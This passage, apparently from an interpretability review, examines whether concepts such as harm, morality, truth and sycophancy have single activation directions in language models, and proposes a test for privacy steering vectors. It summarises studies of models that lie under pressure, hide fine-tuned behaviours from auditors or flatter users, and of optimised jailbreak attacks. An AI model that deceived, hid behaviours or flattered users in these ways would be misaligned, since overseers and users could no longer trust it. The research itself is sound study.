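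Their measure, effective rank, comes from singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction that captures the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of what remains, and so on. If the captured amounts are σ₁², σ₂² and so on up to σₙ², the effective rank at a threshold τ is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ.

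In every layer except the second-to-last, one direction captured at least 95% of the total (an effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.95).

If n vectors have equal length and every pair has cosine c, the first component captures a share of c + (1 − c)/n. For the 55 harm probes, a share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. For the 11 refusal directions in Gemma, the published cosines imply a share of only about 61%, so the harm probes agree far more closely than the refusal directions do.

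This is weaker evidence than it first seems for the claim that a concept with many parts can have a single direction. The study used only ten requests for each kind of harm and compared all of them with the same ten ordinary instructions. By the arithmetic of contrast classes, a cosine of 0.95 means that the part all the directions share is about 4.4 times as long as the part specific to each. The shared part could represent harmfulness or any difference in style between the two datasets. A useful control would be to train 55 probes on harmless topics written in the style of the harm dataset, using the same ten instructions as the contrast class. If their effective rank were also 1, the original result would be weak evidence about harm.

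Other results suggest that the probes learned little about individual kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues grouped the probe directions by similarity and compared the groups with the dataset's broader categories. The average agreement score was 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also looked for the words that activated each probe most strongly. The top ten for weapons at one layer and the top ten for data theft at another shared nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". These look more like vocabulary from news reports than signs of either harm. The 55 probes may be noisy measurements of one distinction rather than of 55 facets that share a direction.

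The probes also transferred poorly to new data. Shah and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful requests and 100 school maths problems, which should be easy to tell apart, and counted a request as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy across layers was 0.65, or 0.60 for probes trained on full activations, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Some middle layers did much better. The 90% accuracy on held-out data may be too optimistic, because the probes were trained on individual tokens. If the data was also split by token, as seems likely with only 20 requests per probe, tokens from the same request appeared in both the training and the test data.

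*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found a very different pattern for two broader risks, harmful content and unsafe use of tools. It computed each direction from its own pairs of safe and unsafe examples, so the two directions didn't share a baseline. Their cosine was close to zero through most layers in both Qwen and Llama. Unstable estimates can't explain this, because estimates of the direction for a single risk agreed well, with cosines reaching 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. An assistant that emails a diagnosis to the wrong person violates privacy by using a tool, so a direction that detects *descriptions* of privacy violations might not detect the act itself.

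### Why a second accurate probe proves little

Shah and colleagues also tested whether each kind of harm had more than one direction. They removed the component along each probe's direction and trained a second probe on what was left. The second probes were still about 87% accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that each kind of harm may have a more complex representation.

However, removing a probe's direction is different from removing the difference between the class means. Suppose harmful requests have the mean activation (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0), with much less noise in the first entry. A probe will rely mainly on the first entry, so let its direction be (1, 0). Removing that component leaves means of (0, 2) and (0, 0), and a second probe can use the second entry. The original means differ only along (1, 1), so removing that component instead makes them equal, and by the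 erasure theorem no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess.

The same thing happens with real data when researchers remove one probe direction after another, as *Null It Out* (2020) proposed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports that this method takes 10–15 rounds to hide gender in word vectors, while removing the single difference vector between the masculine and feminine words hid it in one step.

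The second harm probes also lay mostly along one line, with one direction capturing at least 84% of their total squared length in every layer. We would expect this if the first round had removed only part of a difference that all 55 kinds of harm share. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also removed a harm direction and trained again from scratch, and concluded that the signal was concentrated rather than spread over many directions. Some second probes may still detect real extra structure. To find out, researchers would have to remove the difference vector and then test for each kind of harm separately.

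### Protective steering along the main harm direction

The shared direction was useful for control, whatever it represented. Shah and colleagues steered Llama away from harmfulness along the first component of the 55 probes, at five layers. On 100 harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions. Only 11 responses were unsafe before steering, so this test couldn't show much improvement. In a harder test, with 200 requests that an automated attack had optimised to get harmful answers, steering reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%.

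In Qwen2-7B, steering reduced unsafe responses to the ordinary requests but didn't eliminate them, and the automated attack succeeded every time with or without steering. The probes in Qwen also had a dominant direction, though it was somewhat less dominant. So even if 16 privacy directions had an effective rank of 1, steering along the first component might work well in one model and fail in another.

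The study reports only overall rates, so it can't show whether the protection was equal across the kinds of harm. It also compared erasing the dominant direction with erasing all 55. Both raised the share of safe responses in Llama from 89% to 91%, but a change of two responses is too small to show whether the other 54 directions added anything.

### What a common effect can hide

The refusal experiments show that directions with moderate cosine similarity to each other can still push a model towards the same behaviour. Counting only refusals will miss most of the differences between these directions, which appear in the model's explanations and when researchers erase a direction. The harm experiments also show a common effect, but they are weaker evidence about the differences, because the probes for individual harms may never have captured what was specific to each harm.

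The overall improvements that Zhang, Niu and colleagues got with a single privacy vector are compatible with the model having either one privacy direction or several. Suppose the sixteen harms had separate directions, with cosines of about 0.5 between them, and each direction made the model more cautious. A vector computed from all of them would then reduce leaks and raise scores on many privacy tests, much as it would if the model had only one.

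General caution is also less useful for privacy than for dangerous requests, because it would keep Anna's diagnosis from the ambulance crew as well as from the curious coworker. A request to track someone's phone may call for a refusal, while a meeting summary may only need to leave out one sentence. If steering with a surveillance vector led to refusals and steering with a disclosure vector led to omissions, the difference between the vectors would matter in practice, even if both prevented the same number of leaks.

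The amount of shared structure may also depend on how developers train a model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that refusal can become nearly one-dimensional when the training examples all begin similarly, and that more varied openings can spread it over more directions. A model trained to answer every privacy problem with the same apology might therefore represent privacy more simply than one trained to ask for consent, leave out a name or warn about a hidden camera.

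## Comparative evidence from morality, truthfulness and sycophancy

Different kinds of refusal may share a direction only because they lead to similar replies. Morality is a better comparison for privacy than refusal is, because people make moral judgments about acts as different as cruelty and disloyalty, and theorists disagree about whether those acts have anything in common. Researchers have also looked for directions for truth and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

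### Six moral foundations

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others argue in moral foundations theory that moral judgement rests on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The rival theory of dyadic morality holds that moral judgement is about harm, so people who condemn a traitor do so because they think he is hurting someone. This dispute resembles the one between Prosser and Bloustein over the privacy torts. The evidence from human subjects falls somewhere between the two theories. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that studies of people often find several moral dimensions, but that these are correlated.

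Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one linear probe for each of the six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, which matched a morally charged sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. At a middle layer, the cosine between two foundations' directions averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority). An average of six such directions would have a cosine of about 0.62 with each of them.

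To test whether the method itself makes directions align, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes the same way for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. A further test contrasted six non-moral concepts with a shared set of 40 neutral statements.

| Concepts | Contrast class | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | a neutral twin for each sentence | 0.013 |
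| Six moral foundations | a neutral twin for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | the same 40 neutral statements | 0.53 |

Concepts with little in common can therefore look twice as unified as the moral foundations if they share a contrast class. This is good reason for caution about the 55 harm probes in Llama, which all used the same ten ordinary instructions as their contrast class.

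The comparison between the two sets with twins is fairer, and it suggests that the moral foundations share something, though it's less clear what. Reblitz-Richardson points out that moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and that the experiment doesn't separate moral content from emotion. The non-moral concepts are also a weak comparison, because there's little reason to expect tense and topic to have much in common. Six parts of a single non-moral subject, such as six kinds of illness, might share a component too.

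The small number of examples also adds uncertainty. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions had cosines of only about 0.8 with the originals, even in the more stable layers. The refusal directions in Gemma, which also came from small samples, were far more stable. Independent noise in two directions pulls their cosine towards zero, so the foundations may be more alike than their measured cosines indicate. For example, if each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, an observed cosine of 0.26 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.26/0.8², or about 0.41.

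The choice of texts may matter even more. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from five published vignettes per foundation, written by psychologists. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07–0.21, lower than the average of 0.41 between difference vectors for different foundations within the original dataset. Five vignettes are very few, but surveillance directions computed from different sets of cases may also differ.

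The study also reports that the six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer. This is weak evidence for several distinct parts, because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, which makes five the maximum, and six random directions reach it as well. The cosines are the informative result, since even six directions with cosines of 0.99 would give five dimensions if the small differences between them were unrelated.

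### Moral dilemmas

Some privacy violations belong to two categories, as when someone secretly films a neighbour and posts the video. The direction for such cases might be a mixture of the directions for surveillance and disclosure. Reblitz-Richardson tested a similar idea with dilemmas, using 20 scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations. In one scenario that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain.

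For each kind of dilemma, the study measured how much of the probe direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundations. The average was 11.8% at the best layer, compared with 4.4% for planes of foundations the dilemma didn't involve and about 0.1% for random directions. The dilemma directions are therefore related to the right foundations, but those foundations explain only a small part of them.

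Reblitz-Richardson thinks the other 88% represents the conflict between the two values. It could just as well be noise or style, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs, and the dilemmas are brief stories while the original sentences are plain statements. The two sets of directions for the same foundation shared at most 4% of their squared length (0.21²), so 12% isn't obviously low.

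### Comparing the foundations with one another

Yu and colleagues studied five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, in 14 models with 7–70 billion parameters. They used more than 200 short scenarios for each foundation. They computed difference vectors both against scenarios about other foundations and against breaches of social convention, which are odd but not immoral. They conclude that models separate morality into several "irreducible" dimensions, and that this supports moral foundations theory over the view that morality is all about harm.

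Contrasting the moral foundations with one another can't support this conclusion, because it cancels whatever they share, but it can show how much particular foundations differ. On human-labelled Reddit posts, loyalty and authority were only 0.06–0.27 standard deviations apart in all 14 models, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model may therefore not divide a norm the way a theorist does, and some of Solove's sixteen privacy harms might be as hard to tell apart as loyalty and authority.

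The contrast with social conventions is more useful because it keeps any component that moral violations share. It also suits a privacy researcher better than a neutral twin, since a broken convention is a plausible near miss for a moral violation. But Yu and colleagues mainly compare scores along these vectors, so their results don't show how large the shared component is. The vectors also don't classify ordinary text very well. Across the seven base models (models without instruction training), the median AUROC on Reddit posts was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, even though the researchers picked the best layer for each.

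Distinct directions for betrayal and cruelty are compatible with the view that morality is all about harm. Betrayal and cruelty differ in many ways besides the reason they are wrong, and a model that represents those differences could still judge both by harm alone.

### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral values questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, adding the vector for a foundation raised the model's score for that foundation roughly in proportion to the steering strength. In the 11 models they tested for side effects, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by at most 2.25 points.

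This shows less about separate foundations than it seems to, because the researchers measured each vector's effect only on the matching foundation's score. A care vector that raised all five scores equally would have passed, and so would a vector that made the model choose higher numbers for every question. They also selected the layer with the largest steady increase for each combination. Random vectors might often pass this test too, because small pushes often have proportional effects and we would expect a random vector to raise a given score at about half the layers, but the study doesn't report trying any.

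A further experiment provides better evidence. The researchers made a steering vector by contrasting care directly with authority, which cancelled anything common to both. They then tested the steered models on a different questionnaire and corrected for any general tendency to give high ratings. Answers moved in the predicted direction, towards values such as benevolence and away from values such as tradition, in 64 of 84 cases, though some of these cases are averages of others and so aren't independent. On a single question about political views, only 4 of 14 models moved as predicted. Even so, the difference between care and authority seems to affect behaviour in many of the models.

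Reblitz-Richardson did compare effects across moral foundations, and found that erasing one foundation's direction in OLMo-2 7B disturbed the model's continuations of texts about that foundation more than those of other texts. This is the right kind of measurement, but it also lacks a comparison with random directions, and Reblitz-Richardson calls it preliminary.

### Truth directions change with the layer

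Unlike morality, truth is a single verdict that can apply to statements about any subject. The verdict in contextual integrity is similar in this respect, since "appropriate" can apply to a medical record or a salary. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines how widely a truth direction works, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They began with statements about the locations of cities.

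| Statement | Do city and country match? | Negated? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes | yes |

As in the example of diagnoses and salaries, no weighted sum of the two middle columns gives the verdict.

From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on the statements without "not" separated true from false almost perfectly. In layers 4–10, however, it ranked negated statements the wrong way round, with an AUROC close to 0, probably because it had learned to detect whether the city and country match. By the middle layers, a probe trained the same way also worked on negated statements. This is evidence from a real model that a verdict that depends on a combination of facts can have its own direction, but only after the model has computed the verdict.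 A privacy probe tested at an early layer might therefore detect medical facts going to employers but fail when the patient has consented.

The number of directions can also depend on the layer. Earlier researchers who studied layer 12 had concluded that truth has two dimensions, a general one and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues also found both at that layer, where each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. In later layers, the general direction was dominant. So a study that counts the directions for privacy at one layer may be describing an intermediate stage of the model's computation.

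### Instructions and difficulty

The prompt also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the probe directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones in the early and middle layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so asking for a judgement seems to matter more than the wording. Asking also made some probes generalise better. A probe trained on sums with two operations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities when the prompt included such a question, but transferred poorly without it.

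In their privacy experiment, Wang, Xiong and Shu trained a probe on activations recorded just before the model gave a verdict. The direction that separates violations from harmless messages could be quite different when an assistant is writing an email and hasn't been asked for a verdict.

Truth directions also became less reliable for harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Hard statements are also longer, which may explain part of the decline. Violations of a privacy rule with several exceptions could be similarly difficult to detect, even if simple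 violations have a clear direction.

### Are "true" and "false" opposites?

A single direction for truth seems to imply that falsehood is its exact opposite. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this in 16 models by adding statements about invented things to the true and false ones. A model has no basis for calling a statement such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others.

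The two directions were not opposites, which they would be if truth and falsehood lay on a single line. On a measure that is 1 for two directions on the same line and 2 for perpendicular ones, the main method gave an average of 1.93. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence.

The choice of comparison group may explain why the directions for "true" and "false" aren't opposites. Suppose true statements have the mean activation (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and statements about invented things (0, 3), where the second entry represents only whether a statement is about something invented. If the three groups are equally large, subtracting the mean of all the other statements gives (1.5, −1.5) for "true" and (−1.5, −1.5) for "false". These vectors are perpendicular, even though the mean activations of true and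 false statements are exact opposites.

In this example, one direction is enough to tell true from false, but a second is needed to represent whether the question makes sense. Privacy may also need a second direction, to represent whether the norm applies at all. The fake CNN headline about climate change is neither a privacy violation nor a proper flow of personal information, but a yes/no probe would still give it a score.

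### One honesty direction in four settings

A more encouraging result comes from a group that steered Llama-3.3-70B with a single honesty direction. They wrote 50 scenarios and had the model respond to each under an honest and a malicious system prompt. To find the direction, they trained a linear probe to separate the two sets of responses. Their most effective method changed a token's activation only if the probe classified it as dishonest.

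| Setting | What the researchers measured | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie about facts it knows | honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive the crew | crew's win rate, with only the impostors steered | 49% | 95% |
| AuditBench, in which models hide behaviours they learned in fine-tuning | behaviours that an investigator discovers | about 40% | about 85% |
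| A model that became broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice | honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% |

These are large improvements in very different settings. In the last two, the researchers took the direction from the original model and used it in fine-tuned versions. The direction evidently still worked after that training, unlike the privacy vector in Goel and colleagues' study, which nearly reversed in the final layer.

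However, the steering made the model's answers to ordinary instructions much worse. A judge preferred them to the unsteered model's answers only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Some of the impostors' losses may therefore be due to bad play rather than honesty. A gentler method, which made smaller changes to tokens near the boundary, raised that figure to about 42%. With this method, the MASK score was still 75.5% and the crew still won 80% of games, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on damaging the model.

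The direction was less useful for detecting dishonesty. Many tokens from ordinary tasks scored near the boundary or on the dishonest side, even though those tasks involved no lying. The four results are also overall rates, so they could reflect several distinct kinds of dishonesty that all respond to steering along the same direction.

The honesty result is consistent with the evidence that truth directions vary, because a truth probe has to determine whether a statement is correct, while steering towards honesty only has to make the model more likely to report what it has already worked out. A privacy vector might likewise make a model act on judgements it can already make, such as that a coworker shouldn't hear about Anna's illness, without helping to make them.

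### Agreement and praise

The clearest attempt to steer the parts of a concept separately comes from work on sycophancy. Separate steering could be stronger evidence for distinct parts than an angle between probes, since even perpendicular directions can have the same effect on behaviour. If steering along one direction changes one behaviour but not the other, and the other had room to change, then later layers must process the two directions differently.

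*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement with a true one, and also studies exaggerated praise of the user. The main data were arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly when the user made no claim. For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a sycophantic model agrees, and it may also call the user brilliant.

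In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims but barely changed genuine agreement or praise. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement made it accept fewer true claims and had little effect on the other two behaviors. Adding the direction for praise mainly increased praise. The researchers found the same pattern in two smaller models.

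The separation between praise and agreement is convincing. Adding the praise direction did not make the model accept many more false claims, and adding the agreement direction did not make it praise users much more.

The separation between the two kinds of agreement is less certain, because a model with only one control for agreement could produce the results that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. The unsteered model already accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Turning up a single control would therefore make it accept false claims while genuine agreement stayed at its maximum, and turning it down would make it reject true claims while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that the behaviours remained separable in harder tests, including long conversations without a fixed template. Those tests are better evidence if the models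 were already sycophantic before steering.

The change in the cosine also has a simple explanation. Suppose an activation has one entry for whether a reply agrees with the user and another for whether the reply is correct.

| Reply | Activation | Minus the average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, 0) | (2/3, −2/3) |
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Correct disagreement | (0, 1) | (−2/3, 2/3) |
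| Incorrect disagreement | (0, 0) | (−2/3, −2/3) |

The difference vectors for the two kinds of agreement are perpendicular. In an early layer, where the model hasn't yet computed whether the reply is correct, the second entry would be zero for all four, and the two vectors would be identical. The model may therefore represent sycophancy by combining agreement and correctness, without a separate feature for it. Directions for surveillance and disclosure could similarly be different mixtures of simpler features, such as a lack of consent and the presence of an outsider.

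### Two kinds of sycophantic agreement

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement further, into factual and opinion cases. In the factual cases, a model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In the opinion cases, it takes a neutral position and then adopts the user's view. The researchers trained probes on one kind of case or on a mixture, and tested them on both kinds.

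| Model | Training data | AUROC on factual cases | AUROC on opinion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| | opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| | both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy seem to be closely related in Gemma and largely separate in Llama. In Gemma, their difference vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and steering with either vector worked well on both kinds. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11. The opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11. So a concept that has nearly one direction in one model can have two in another.

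In Llama, a single direction trained on both kinds detected each as well as the specialised probes did, even though the two steering vectors were almost perpendicular. Baez and colleagues emphasise that this mixed probe brought little improvement, but for anyone who needs only a detector, it matters more that the probe did no worse. If a privacy probe trained on surveillance detected disclosure poorly, its training data might only have left something out, so the result wouldn't show that privacy needs two probes.

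Using separate vectors improved control somewhat. Among settings that met the researchers' quality limit, the lowest sycophancy rates in Llama with one combined vector were 11% for factual cases and 14% for opinion cases. With two separately adjustable vectors, they were 9% and 7%. The improvement comes from finding a better mixture of the two vectors. Using two vectors also gave the researchers many more settings to choose from, which makes a lower minimum more likely even by chance.

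### Which case is most like privacy?

Morality is the closest to privacy in subject matter, because moral foundations, like Solove's privacy harms, are different ways an act can be wrong. But Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, which is like separating texts about cameras from texts about gardens. A representation of a privacy norm would also have to distinguish a camera in a tenant's bedroom, which violates the norm, from one in a bank vault, which doesn't. The moral experiments therefore show more about how models represent topics and kinds of concern than about how they represent whether an act is wrong.

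The simple truth statements are a better analogy for a verdict under contextual integrity, because in both cases the answer depends on how the parts fit together. They are easier in one respect, because people agree on where Paris is but not on whether Anna's husband may tell her coworkers about her illness. A model trained on people's writing may not have a settled answer to the privacy question to represent.

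Praise and agreement are the most clearly separable behaviours, but they also differ the most in what the model writes. The contrast between them is more like that between refusing a request and leaving out a name than that between surveillance and disclosure. Factual and opinion sycophancy are a closer parallel to surveillance and disclosure, since the model gives in to the user in both and only the circumstances differ. Whether those two kinds of sycophancy were separable depended on the model, so a result about privacy in Llama may not hold in Gemma.

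## Testing whether one vector is enough before using it

Since models differ, anyone who wants to steer privacy has to test the vector on the model they plan to use. Some checks take little work because they need only the examples used to build the vector. Others require steering the model and measuring what else changes.

### What predicts reliable steering

Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering vectors that work on average can fail on many individual inputs, and that success depends more on the dataset than on the model. Joschka Braun looked for the reason in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. For each behaviour, he computed a difference vector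 from 250 pairs of answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, added it at layer 13, and measured on 500 new questions whether the model leaned more towards the intended answer.

The vector pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

Vectors were more reliable when the activation differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had equal length, ratios of 2 and 4 would correspond to average cosines of 0.25 and 0.06 between two randomly chosen differences, so the differences are quite scattered even for the most steerable behaviours.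 Vectors also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector.

These correlations come from one model, on questions with one-token answers. Agreement can also be misleading, because when Braun put the same kind of instruction before the examples, the differences agreed much more closely but the vectors weren't clearly more reliable. Across seven prompt formats, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 but performed about equally well. A low cosine between a surveillance vector and a disclosure vector might therefore reflect only differences in how the researcher wrote the prompts.

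*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a different predictor. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer and measures how often the correct next word already ranks first. Across 24 concepts with matched question formats, this score had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Across tasks with different formats, the correlation was only 0.18. The method needs a one-word answer, so it might predict whether a vector changes a model's answer to "Does this violate privacy?", but not whether the vector makes the model leave a diagnosis out of a summary.

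It also matters whether the test uses the task's labels. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) studied sentence-embedding models, which turn text into vectors but don't write replies. On film-review sentiment, a stability measure that used the labels correlated with steerability at 0.96, compared with about 0.10 for one that didn't.

For privacy, a researcher can compare agreement *within* each harm to agreement *between* harms. Let Wᵢ be the average dot product of two different pairs' differences for harm i, and Bᵢⱼ the average dot product of a difference for harm i and one for harm j. Independent noise averages out of both, so

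cos(i, j) ≈ Bᵢⱼ / √(WᵢWⱼ).

This helps distinguish noisy examples from distinct facets, which a single average over all pairs can't do. Suppose the differences have length one, W is 0.25 for every harm and B is 0.065 for every pair of harms. The directions for any two harms then have a cosine of 0.26. Pooling all sixteen harms equally would give an average cosine of 0.08 between differences and a length ratio of 3.6, close to the least steerable behaviours in the thesis. If the sixteen directions were identical, the ratio would stay at 2, its value within each harm.

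### Side effects on other behaviours

A privacy vector may also change behaviour that has nothing to do with privacy. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that began in 2025 as SteeringControl, measured such effects in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five steering methods to remove refusal, to reduce two kinds of hallucination and to reduce two kinds of demographic bias. They then tested the steered models on the rest of a collection of 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects is

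√((Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)/n),

where each Δ is the change in score on a dataset that the steering didn't target. Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling. For example, changes of +3, −4 and 0 points have an average of only −0.3, but the measure gives 2.9.

By this measure, side effects on reasoning stayed below 2%, so a researcher who checked only reasoning would have thought the steering almost harmless. But social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking, got worse by up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

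Steering one part of a concept sometimes harmed another part. In Qwen, reducing bias on questions about stereotypes could increase agreement with toxic statements about the same kinds of groups. In Llama, two methods reduced the number of invented facts, but one made the model more faithful to the text it was given and the other made it less faithful. A vector that reduces disclosure could likewise make the model handle surveillance worse, and whether it does might depend on how the researcher computed the vector.

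Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt's activation resembled a stored example vector. This kept the full effect on refusal with much smaller side effects. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that the steering often switched on at the wrong time. Steering for privacy could have the same problem, since a request to forward a colleague's email looks like ordinary office work.

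### Choosing a vector for each input

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a reason why one vector can work on one input and fail on a similar one. For each input, it splits the vector into a part along that input's own concept direction and a perpendicular part. The perpendicular part can help or hinder steering, and may have opposite effects on two inputs with similar concept directions.

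If so, it might help to choose the vector separately for each input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, do this in selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To make a model more truthful, they follow three steps in each head:

1. Sort the activations of true answers into two to six clusters, and those of false answers into the same number.
2. Pair each false cluster with a true one so that the resulting difference vectors align with one another as closely as possible.
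3. For each new input, add the difference vector that aligns best with the input's own activation.

The evaluation tested six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Answers score higher when they are both true and informative, because a model could avoid every false statement by always replying "I have no comment". The last column below leaves out Gemma-2-2B.

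| Method | Same operation for every input? | Average gain, six models | Average gain, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One difference vector per head | yes | 16% | 6% |
| SEA, which projects activations onto chosen subspaces | yes | 17% | 21% |
| IDEEA, best-aligned vector | no | 34% | 20% |

Gemma-2-2B accounts for half of IDEEA's average gain, because its score rose from 0.28 to 0.57. On the other five models, SEA did about as well without choosing anything by input. IDEEA did better than a single difference vector per head on four models and slightly worse on two. A second version, which uses the vector of the nearest cluster, gained 28.5% on average. So choosing by input often improves on one vector, but other methods can too.

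The clusters may not be aspects of truthfulness. The algorithm finds them without labels, and Wang and colleagues only speculate that they correspond to confident answers, careful hedges and refusals. Privacy cases might similarly cluster by subject, such as health, money and location, rather than by type of privacy concern, such as surveillance and disclosure.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to a model's attention weights on examples of many concepts, instead of using clusters, so the effect on the activations varies with the context. The method scored higher than prompting in all six models on the concept-steering benchmark AxBench. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it scored 1.62 out of 2, and prompting scored 0.97. The paper also compares the average shift in activations for each concept with the ordinary difference vector. The two agreed much more closely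 for some concepts than for others. Low agreement doesn't show that a concept needs several directions, because some other fixed vector might still work.

### A proposed test for the sixteen harms

Zhang, Niu and colleagues didn't report how their pooled privacy vector affected each harm, and Wang, Xiong and Shu didn't compare their three vectors with random ones. A test designed around Solove's taxonomy could fill both gaps.

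For each of the sixteen harms, researchers would write 250 pairs of cases, using 150 to compute a vector and 100 to test it. Each pair would match a violation with a similar case that isn't one. For interrogation, a job interviewer might ask an applicant whether she plans to have children, and in the matched case a fertility doctor would ask a patient the same question. For secondary use, a clinic might give patients' phone numbers to an insurance salesman, and in the matched case to the courier who delivers their medicine. The pairs should vary in what makes the second case acceptable. If consent made the difference every time, all sixteen vectors might align because they represent the word "agreed".

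The researchers would compute every vector at the same layer with the same prompt format, scale all of them to the same length, and fill in two 16-by-16 tables. Each cell in the reading table would give the AUROC with which one harm's vector separates violations from matched cases for another harm. Each cell in the steering table would give the change in the share of appropriate replies on one harm's test requests when the researchers add another harm's vector. Holding back should be appropriate for half of the test requests and helping for the other half, so that a model doesn't score higher just by refusing more often.

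The test also needs several controls:

- **A pooled vector** that gives every harm equal weight, plus versions that each leave out one harm and face a test on that harm.
- **Twenty random vectors** of the same length, added at the same layer.
- **Other wrongs**, such as plagiarism and shoplifting, with their own matched cases. If the privacy vectors detect these equally well, what they share is probably wrongdoing in general.
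- **Unrelated requests**, including everyday instructions, moral questions and attempts to get flattery, because reasoning tests alone would miss most of the side effects that Siu and colleagues found.

Researchers should choose the layer and strength using examples that are not in the test set, then keep both fixed during testing. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) applies a similar rule, testing at one fixed setting whether each method has its intended effect, preserves the model's abilities and stays robust under stress.

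With 200 test requests per harm, the main steering table and its controls would take about 120,000 replies. A share measured on 200 requests has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. About 13 of the 256 cells would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so averages over many cells are much more reliable evidence than any single cell.

### A worked example with three harms

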